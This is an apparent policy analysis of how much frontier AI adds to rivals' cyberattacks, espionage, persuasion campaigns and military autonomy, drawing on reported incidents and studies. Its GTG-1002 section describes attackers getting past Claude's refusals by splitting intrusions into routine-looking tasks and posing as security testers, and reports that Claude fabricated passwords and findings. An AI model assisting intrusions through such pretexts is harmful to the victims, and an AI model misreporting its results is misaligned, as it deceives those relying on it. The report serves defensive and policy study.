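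CSIS reports that most assessments expect China to have comparable models in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. Lewis cites a Chinese announcement of two or three programmes that match Mythos at finding flaws. Kimi K3's poor results don't contradict the announcement, because they were for writing exploits, and secret Chinese models may be better than published ones.

Even a few months' lead can matter a lot, because patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it to get in. A rival that had sole use of a model like Mythos Preview for three months could still have access to some of the systems it broke into years later. This is a strong reason to give defenders each new model first, and it applies again whenever a model makes a similar jump in capability.

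The threat of cyberattack is a weaker reason to hold a permanent lead. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a rival six months behind can complete tasks about two-fifths as long as the leader's. But a water company has to withstand whatever the rival's models can do, and in six months they will be able to do what the leader's can do today, even if the leader's have improved by then.

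## Espionage: AI as a collector and analyst of secrets

Intelligence services can probably steal far more than their staff can read. In the espionage scenario, a rival's services use AI to remove that limit. Models break into many organisations at once, sort what they take, and search years of stored data. They might also pick out people to recruit, for instance by matching a bank's records of unpaid debts with a stolen list of people with security clearances. In another version, the models find ways to break encryption.

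Breaking into a computer network to spy takes much the same skills as attacking a power grid. But a spy wants the network to keep working and nobody to notice the intrusion, so a lot depends on what AI adds once the intruder is inside.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and traced it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

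The operators wrote software that split each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine security work. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defences.

A person chose the target. In one example, Claude then mapped the network, found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and checked that the code worked. This took 1 to 4 hours, including the steps after the break-in, and an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems. In one database theft, it spent 2 to 6 hours copying account details, creating a hidden account for later use, sorting the data by intelligence value and writing a summary. The operator needed 5 to 20 minutes to approve what to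 take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. One operator could have supervised about twenty thefts at once, based on the database figures.

But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. If checking took an hour for each theft, one person could supervise only two to six thefts. The group's tools were also mostly free and widely available. Analysts whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite thought the novelty was in the coordination and volume.

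Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that AI attacks are serious and that it catches them. Later accounts mostly repeat its figures. Anthropic described no attempt to find people to recruit, so that part of the scenario is still a prediction.

GTG-1002 still seems to be the best-documented case. An index of malicious software links 37 tracked groups to a report on misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026, but Anthropic uses such labels for criminals as well as spies. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* quotes the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying that November 2026 brought more cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. Burnham also confirmed that attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, though that could be crime as easily as espionage.

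### Spying through an American company's servers

GTG-1002 used an American model even though Anthropic was restricting Chinese customers. A rule about nationality does little to stop an intelligence service, which can open accounts in someone else's name. The licensing order of June 2026 had a similar weakness. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Claude's refusals didn't stop GTG-1002 either, because no single request revealed what the group was doing.

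Monitoring detected the group through its sustained activity, but late. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts and warned the victims. By then the group had apparently passed its access to some networks on to other teams, so the bans may not have ended the spying.

The group also let a company in a rival country see its targets, its methods and some of what it stole. A more careful intelligence service would run an open-weight or stolen model on its own machines. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 can already do some of this work against weakly defended networks. Stricter vetting of API customers would still help against a group that wants the best model enough to risk exposure. But it would also push some spies towards models that no American company can monitor. This is a real drawback, because the victims of GTG-1002 were warned as a result of Anthropic's monitoring.

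### Reading what has been stolen

Spies were stealing data in bulk before they had AI agents. In the campaign that Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, Chinese hackers got into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen to spy on their customers. They used the portals that phone companies maintain for court-ordered wiretaps, according to TechRider.ro's *Marea Britanie șterge pe ascuns sfaturile legate de criptare*, a Romanian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. An intelligence service that can already do this may find AI more useful for analyzing data than for stealing it.

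Suppose an intelligence agency holds 100 million stolen messages, of which 1,000 are valuable. At a minute each, reading them all would take about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 people working for a year. A model could instead flag the messages that look worth reading. Both hypothetical models below find 900 of the 1,000 valuable messages, but the weaker one wrongly flags one in every 1,000 worthless messages, while the stronger one flags only one in every 100,000.

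| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable messages flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Worthless messages flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Time to check them all | about 1,700 hours | about 32 hours |

The weaker model already cuts the checking from 800 years of one analyst's time to ten months, and the stronger model cuts it to less than a week. At 500 tokens per message and $1 per million tokens, one pass through the archive costs $50,000. An archive a thousand times larger would cost $50 million, which a large state could easily afford. So an older or open model is probably good enough for simple sorting, and a shortage of the best chips wouldn't prevent it.

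The case for frontier models is stronger in harder analysis, such as identifying an anonymous source inside a ministry, which might require connecting small hints across thousands of documents. Mistakes are also more serious in this work. An operator can test a made-up password in seconds, but a made-up conclusion about somebody's loyalty might take weeks to disprove, and a service that acted on it could approach the wrong person and expose its own officers. Until models make things up less often, analysts will have to check anything important against the original documents.

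### A new attack on encryption

Two computers can agree on a secret key over the open internet by using a mathematical problem that an eavesdropper can't solve in a reasonable time. The older methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, use problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve, though nobody has built one yet. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first replacements in August 2024. They include ML-KEM, which sets up keys, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures to prove who sent something. Both use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

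On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, all by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of lattice encryption. The fourth describes a new attack that a quantum computer could use against lattices with the kind of repeating structure found in both standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, had seen the results two weeks earlier and published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day.

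A structured lattice consists of *k* blocks of size *n*. For a fixed number of blocks, the new attack takes about *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup> steps, which grows much more slowly than an exponential. As a simplified comparison, suppose one attack takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps and another takes *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, with logarithms to base 2. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup> for the first attack, but only from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>81</sup> for the second. Bigger blocks therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

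The simplified figures leave out what makes the real attack impractical. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and add more blocks for extra security, so they don't grow in the direction where the new attack does best. The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. NIST (2026) remains confident in the standards.

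A different discovery matters more to spies, but very little about it is public. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's papers. The NCSC learned of it through classified channels and refused to name the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, attributes the unpublished findings to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

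### If a rival found it first

When an American lab finds a weakness and reports it, people stop using the weak method. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack by Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed signature method. HAWK's designers, who had known about the attack since June, withdrew the method 17 hours after the announcement. The newsletter qtonicquantum points out that HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and passed two rounds of expert review.

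A rival that found such a weakness could keep it secret. Its targets would go on trusting the method and might adopt it more widely. Judging by HAWK, human experts could miss the problem for years, but other AI models might find it much sooner. If OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weakness independently, a rival's secret might not last long either.

A secret way to break encryption could be worth a lot even if it didn't stay secret for long, because it could be used on recorded traffic. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose an embassy sends a message in 2027 that must stay secret until 2045. The embassy changes to new encryption in 2030, and a rival learns to break the old kind in 2035. The rival can't read messages sent after the change, but it can read the 2027 message, which must stay secret for another ten years. A message about next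 week's meeting would be worthless by 2035.

This makes codebreaking different from ordinary hacking, where a patch protects a system from the day somebody installs it. New encryption does not protect copies that a rival already holds. If withholding a model delayed the rival's breakthrough by six months, the embassy's message would still be sensitive for nine and a half years after the breakthrough. Changing the encryption a year earlier, in 2029, would keep another year of messages out of the rival's archive.

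Spies also have easier ways to steal secrets than breaking encryption. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes an expert who says attackers very rarely attack the cryptography itself and instead target its implementation. GTG-1002 used stolen passwords and software flaws. Once inside a network, an intruder can often read data that the victim's computers have already decrypted. Codebreaking would matter most against targets that a rival can't hack, such as a well-guarded military network whose traffic the rival can still record.

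### How much withholding would help

Espionage can do grave harm, though less visibly than a blackout. Exposed agents can't become anonymous again. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* makes a similar point about stolen face and fingerprint data, which people can't change as they would a password. The severity of the harm depends on whose secrets the rival gets.

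Some parts of the scenario need frontier models much more than others. Sorting stolen messages hardly needs them, but getting into well-defended networks does, for the same reasons as any other cyberattack. Finding new mathematical attacks seems to need them most, since Anthropic's lattice results came from a model it hasn't released. But once somebody has found an attack, others can use it without the model, so a government would also have to withhold the finding, which is difficult. The day before Anthropic's announcement, the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a scrambled version of the main paper's title, and others had unscrambled it by the next morning.

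Defending against codebreaking is slow, but governments have to fund it anyway because of quantum computers. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Much of the remaining work is inside large organisations, and the NCSC's technology chief compares it to fixing the Y2K bug. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives the American deadlines: the end of 2030 for setting up keys on the most important federal systems, 2031 for signatures and 2035 for most of the rest. NIST now plans to retire the old methods sooner, but hasn't given new dates. In the meantime, organisations can divide up their networks so that one break-in exposes less, and delete records they no longer need.

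A lead of several months is too short to complete a change that takes at least four years, but it gives American labs time to attack their own country's encryption first and warn people about what they find. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that people with the best models should be encouraged to try such attacks, because only surviving them would make cryptography more trustworthy.

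## Persuasion campaigns: how much frontier AI adds

A rival could also use personal data it has stolen to influence people. Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, argues in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* that China's thefts of American personnel files and hotel records look more dangerous now that AI can use those records for propaganda.

In the persuasion scenario, a rival's models hold personal conversations with millions of foreign citizens, perhaps for months, to shift votes, weaken support for an ally or confuse the public during a crisis. Taiwan is an obvious target. According to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026), Taiwan's National Security Bureau thinks China aims to deepen divisions there, weaken people's will to resist, make allies less willing to help and win support for its own position.

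A rival could use AI to persuade people in three ways. It could have models argue with people openly, for instance by text message. It could run a popular chatbot that covertly slants its answers. Or it could create many fake accounts to make an opinion look more common than it is. Researchers have run good experiments on open argument and at least one on covertly slanted chatbots, but they know much less about the effects of fake accounts.

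### Open argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

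| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They still lost to the models, mainly because they couldn't write fast enough. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had been coached for another eight hours.

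Volume seems to matter because more text contains more claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

Talking to a model also increased how much people gave to charity. In the last experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had spent years raising money for the charity.

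The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months. A state that wanted to change an election result would therefore have to reach people shortly before the vote or keep talking to them. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, a serious gap because the scenario assumes they do.

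Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on earlier experiments about real elections, in which about one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, changed their voting intention after talking to a partisan chatbot. The models included China's DeepSeek. Another experiment, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, found that conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days but did not make them more confident. Weakening people's confidence would suit a rival that only wants them to doubt an alliance.

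### Covert steering

A chatbot that millions of people use every day already has an audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot could persuade its users. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

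Eight weeks of covert steering moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The researchers conclude that most experiments overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users engage with a political argument.

This is the best evidence on covert steering so far, but it covers one policy per person over two months. A chatbot that slanted its answers on many subjects for years might do more. Even a 1-point shift among 100 million users would be a million people, enough to decide a very close referendum.

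The rival would first need a chatbot that foreigners want to use, and a better model would attract more users. Denying China frontier AI might therefore make its chatbots less popular. But if the United States also restricted its own models in other countries, it would push people there towards Chinese ones. Chinese open-weight models already have many users abroad.

### Why size matters less than training

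Having the most computing power would give an actor a much more persuasive model only if persuasion improved quickly with scale. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using 19 models, 707 political issues and more than 42,000 people in Britain. They estimated that ten times as much training compute would add only 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, which was typically around 10.

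Differences in later training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The newer version also beat Grok 3, which used perhaps twelve times as much compute. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be persuasive.

The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, more persuasive. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn Llama wrote at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o, a model that had used about fifty times as much compute.

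The small model had some help from the predictor, which was a version of GPT-4o. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Chinese developers have had models at least as good for a long time. A rival could copy the whole method without any current American model.

Giving the models information about the person they were talking to made their arguments only 0.4 points more persuasive. This counts against Benson's fear about stolen records as far as tailoring arguments goes, but a rival could still use the records to decide whom to contact.

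Written messages show the same pattern. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 models and found that the best were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which most models can now do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven frontier models and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

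All these experiments measured skill in a single message or conversation. They didn't test whether a better model could plan a campaign or run thousands of accounts without getting caught, and frontier models may have a bigger advantage there.

### Finding an audience

Participants in most of these experiments were paid to talk, but a foreign government would have to persuade strangers to reply. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that making a model persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, which is a saving but not a dramatic one.

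American campaigns provide a rough figure for reach. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a Democratic firm said it had sent over 3 million texts before the 2026 midterms, leading to about 35,000 conversations. If a rival sent 10 million texts to Americans with the same response rate, and one in 25 of the people who replied changed their vote, about 4,700 votes would change.

| Campaign | Conversations | Votes changed at first |
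|---|---|---|
| 10 million texts | 117,000 | 4,700 |
| The same, using a model with ten times the training compute | 117,000 | 5,400 |
| The same, but twice as many people reply | 233,000 | 9,300 |

The second row assumes that votes move in proportion to opinions, so adding 1.6 points to 10 changes 16 per cent more votes. The figures in all three rows are probably too high, since people who answer a stranger's text may be harder to persuade than study participants. Still, the rival gains far more from getting replies than from a better model.

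Fake accounts, one way to get attention, can argue with people as well as repeat slogans. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts argued with users on Reddit, and which the researchers had to abandon. The most detailed evidence of a state-linked effort is a 399-page leak from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. GoLaxy is one of several for-profit firms that do influence work for the Chinese Communist Party, as *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes.

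GoLaxy's system follows political news, picks out influential people, writes posts in different styles and publishes them through hundreds of fake accounts. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. The company held about 23 million household registration records from Taiwan, roughly one for every resident, and listed a Chinese military unit for psychological operations among its clients. It planned at least 100 virtual characters that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. The Record reports that GoLaxy also used DeepSeek's models and kept files on at least 117 members of Congress.

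But some of the documents are sales material, and the company denied the reports. According to its own papers, the supply of convincing accounts is a bottleneck. To avoid detection, each cluster of accounts needs its own device and operator, plus foreign phone numbers and internet addresses. A better language model doesn't supply any of these. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four accounts to GoLaxy, though a well-hidden network would also leave few traces.

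### What state campaigns have achieved

GoLaxy's operations seem to have stayed within Asia and the Pacific, according to an essay by the researchers who publicised the documents, quoted in Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*. Nobody has shown how many opinions the operations changed. In a Lawfare discussion, the same researchers described how hard it is to measure the effect of such campaigns.

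Other states were active before the American midterms of November 2026. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* describes a Russian operation, Doppelgänger, that used more than 50 fake accounts, over 1,000 automated ones and more than 150,000 posts on X. OpenAI reported in October that an Iran-linked campaign had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States. The research company Graphika found three groups of China-linked accounts that got most of their attention from one another. American intelligence agencies judged foreign efforts minimal overall.

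There is no evidence that any of these campaigns changed the outcome of a vote, but no one has measured their effects well enough to rule out small ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that the experimental results have not carried over into the real world. That may go too far, because some operations stay hidden for years, and a vote that one party won easily is a poor test of a method that might sway a few thousand people.

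A persuasion campaign may also matter without changing votes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026) argues that Chinese accounts in Taiwan are used less to promote China than to turn people against their own government. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes in Singapore, told CNA that fakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. In the first days of a blockade, a rival might need only to spread doubt about whether official instructions were genuine, so it wouldn't matter that the effect faded within months. The experiments tested opinions on policy in ordinary times, so they provide little evidence about this case, but spreading confusion at scale doesn't obviously require a frontier model.

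### Defending a public, and denying the model

Labels that only identify text as AI-written don't protect people from being persuaded by it. According to Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*, a study of 1,601 Americans found that AI-written arguments moved opinion by nearly 10 points whether or not readers knew a model had written them.

Telling people what the model is trying to do may work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants saw a card with the chatbot's aim and exact instructions before they talked to it. The card weakened the chatbot's influence on all 60 issues tested, by at least 2 points each. But *Just the Facts* (2026), which used AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories, found no detectable difference when participants knew that the model would try to persuade them. Perhaps people resist less when the evidence is good, or need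 to see the actual instructions before they resist.

A hostile state won't attach such a card to its messages, but a general warning doesn't need its cooperation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before a conversation gave some protection. Governments can also pay people to find and correct false stories quickly. The Taipei Times (2026) credits Taiwan's fact-checkers with a central part in countering Chinese operations during the 2024 election, but warns that they are short of money. The United States cut its own election protection teams in 2025.

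These defences are imperfect, but they cost little and work against any model. Denying a rival frontier models would do much less. A campaign that split an alliance or paralysed a government in wartime could do grave harm, but China already has older models that can do most of the persuading, and no export rule can take them back. Monitoring API customers is still worthwhile because it can expose campaigns that use American models.

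There may be a better case for withholding data. The UK AI Security Institute does not share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because conversations labeled with how much each one changed someone's mind could be used to train a more persuasive model. A state could pay for its own experiments, so withholding the transcripts would do little beyond adding some expense and delay.

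## Military autonomy: drones, targeting and command

In the military scenario, a country fields swarms of autonomous drones, faster targeting software and AI that helps commanders plan before its opponent does. It then wins a regional war, most plausibly over Taiwan, or looks so likely to win that nobody resists. In a rarer version, AI helps a country find its enemy's nuclear missile submarines or mobile launchers. The country could then hope to destroy them in a first strike, and the enemy could no longer count on being able to retaliate.

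These uses need very different kinds of AI. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

| Use | AI it needs | Effect of losing access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a drone into its target | A small vision model on board | Almost none |
| Spotting targets in images | Specialised vision models and military data | Small |
| Detecting submarines | Sonar models and ocean data | Probably small |
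| Combining intelligence, planning and assigning targets | Large language models | Moderate, since older models can do part of the work |
| Designing weapons | Large models and simulations | Possibly large, but only after years |

### Drones in Ukraine

Drones account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, according to a former defence minister quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). People still fly most of them. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that drones with autonomous functions seem to make up a small percentage of the millions both sides have used, though there is no reliable count.

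Autonomy has spread mainly because it counters jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Ukrainian Lupynis-10-TFL-1 drone. The pilot flies it towards a target, locks on and lets go of the control stick, and an onboard microcomputer steers it through the last 500 metres. The computer runs a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company that makes the drone, told NPR that this AI was "very different" from the data-centre AI behind Claude.

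Ukraine's defence ministry tested seven companies' drone guidance systems in 2026, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. A company passed if it scored two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven did. The standard isn't very strict, since a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. But the ministry says that hits with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of the year, so the technology works well enough for soldiers to want it.

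Russia has gone further in removing the operator. Salon reports that Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer inside recovered V2U drones, even though Western sanctions ban its sale to Russia. Versions recovered in late 2025 had no outside communications, which suggests they chose their own targets after launch. In July 2026 a different Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. People had selected the station, and the software picked the exact point to hit.

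An embargo on frontier models would not have stopped any of this, and an embargo on small computers has already failed. Battlefield data is harder to get. The UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* announces that up to 12 British companies will be able to use a Ukrainian database with more than 6 million detections of tanks, artillery, infantry and other objects. China has not fought a large war since 1979, so it has no similar data of its own, although Russia could share what it has collected. Western governments might slow China's drone development more by guarding this data than by withholding a language model.

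### Targeting in the Iran war

The best public evidence on large models in combat comes from the American air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts intelligence reports and surveillance footage on one map and detects possible targets. According to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*, Anthropic's Claude worked inside Maven and recommended what to hit and with which weapon. The head of US Central Command, Admiral Cooper, said that people always make the final decision but that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, as DefenseScoop reported.

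CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. That figure doesn't measure how much the language model, Claude, contributed, because Maven has many other functions and planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance.

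The pace also fell. Central Command's total had passed 13,000 targets by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. That leaves about 12,000 for the 40 days after the first day, or 300 a day. The software had presumably not become slower, so commanders may have been running short of worthwhile targets, aircraft or missiles. When a force is short of munitions, finding targets faster adds little, although choosing better ones still helps. In a long war over Taiwan, weapons production might therefore matter more than AI models, which would favour China because of its larger industrial base.

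Speed also leaves less time for checking. Twenty people working round the clock to check 1,000 targets in a day would have under half an hour for each. On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that investigators had found the United States responsible. It is unclear whether AI had any part in selecting the school.

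The Pentagon then had to replace Claude during the war. Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards because of concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, Ubirata Online's Brazilian summary of BBC reporting, says that Claude was so deeply integrated into Maven that its use continued for months, until October. *Pentagon officials say Grok was used to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran* (Sunil, 2026) reports that by June officials were saying that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had supported strikes on Iran. No single company's model seems to have been essential, but both were leading American models, so the switch doesn't show whether an older or weaker one would have been good enough.

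An Iran-linked group also used an American model, Anthropic's Claude, to locate American naval forces and draw up targeting recommendations, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. Claude combined satellite images, ship and aircraft tracking data and the captions of military photographs. Anthropic banned the account and told the US government. The company blocks access from Iran, but CBS News notes that users can get around this with a foreign phone number and software that disguises their location. All of the material Claude used was public, and much of the task was sorting and cross-referencing, so an open-weight model could probably have done a fair amount of it.

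### Chinese procurement records

Anthropic's statement that the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles goes further than the public research. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe a notice in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. CSET collects such notices, which show that somebody in the PLA wanted a system, but not that anyone delivered it or that it worked.

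*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. But most of the budgets were relatively small, none of the requests was for a major weapons system, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. The researchers think many of the requests were experiments from which the PLA expected little. They can't tell which products worked or whether any unit adopted them, and the data don't include classified purchases.

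Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices naming DeepSeek over six months on a platform that posts around 25,000 a day. The Taipei Times reported that Reuters could not verify all of these tenders. 100 Trust, a private company and one of the biggest contractors, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors, so this military demand doesn't depend entirely on American chips.

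Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some praise it for running on modest hardware and expect it to help drones keep working when an enemy jams their communications. Others, at an army artillery academy, say the R1 model is too large for small unmanned vehicles and that V3 sometimes gives unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defence research institutes also complain of small test samples and results they can't reproduce when a network is under stress.

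McFaul and Bresnick nonetheless make a reasonable case for restricting chips. China's best models come from commercial labs, and the PLA uses those models, so anything that slows the labs should eventually slow the PLA. They also found hundreds of requests for American-designed hardware, despite Jensen Huang's claim that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. One request, from a PLA laboratory in May 2025, was for sixteen Nvidia H100s to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Export controls are unlikely to stop the military from getting so few chips, though they might keep a commercial lab from getting 100,000.

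Frontier models can also improve the small models on drones indirectly, through distillation. Distilled models gain only some of the larger model's abilities, but a drone needs only a few. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Researchers at a PLA university described using distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video with its communications cut. A PLA cyber unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model for use inside military networks. GPT-3.5 was several years old when the unit published its paper, which suggests that the PLA can get some value from models far behind the frontier.

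### Finding submarines

Probasco and colleagues found many PLA requests for undersea detection technology. The PLA wants AI to recognise submarines from sonar recordings and to help torpedoes home in on them. It also wants to map the ocean's normal noise, salinity and temperature, because a faint sound is easier to pick out against a known background. The requests are at least as consistent with preparing for a war over Taiwan, in which American attack submarines could play a large part, as with a plan to destroy nuclear forces. They are not evidence that China can now find submarines it couldn't find before.

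Detection would also have to become extremely good before it threatened nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea, and its rival has the same chance of tracking each one.

| Chance of tracking each submarine | Chance of tracking all four at once | Chance that at least one escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 94% |
| 90% | 66% | 34% |
| 99% | 96% | 4% |

A single surviving submarine can destroy many cities, so even a rival with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of the four would be taking an enormous risk. That calculation assumes the four chances are independent, but a new kind of sensor might expose all the submarines together. Developing one would depend mostly on physics and years of ocean data. A frontier model might help scientists design the sensor, but the navy would still have to build and deploy it.

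### Weeks or years

Procurement experience supports Jeffrey Ding's view that armies adopt new AI more slowly than Anthropic's "weeks, not years" suggests. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, so the system had been in development for nearly nine years when the Iran war began. Even the PLA's small experiments, which are quick by military standards, usually give suppliers months to deliver, and soldiers then have to test the product and learn to use it. But once a system like Maven exists, engineers can put a newer model into it without rebuilding the rest. An army with a working command platform might therefore benefit from a new model within months, perhaps less, while an army without one has to build the platform first.

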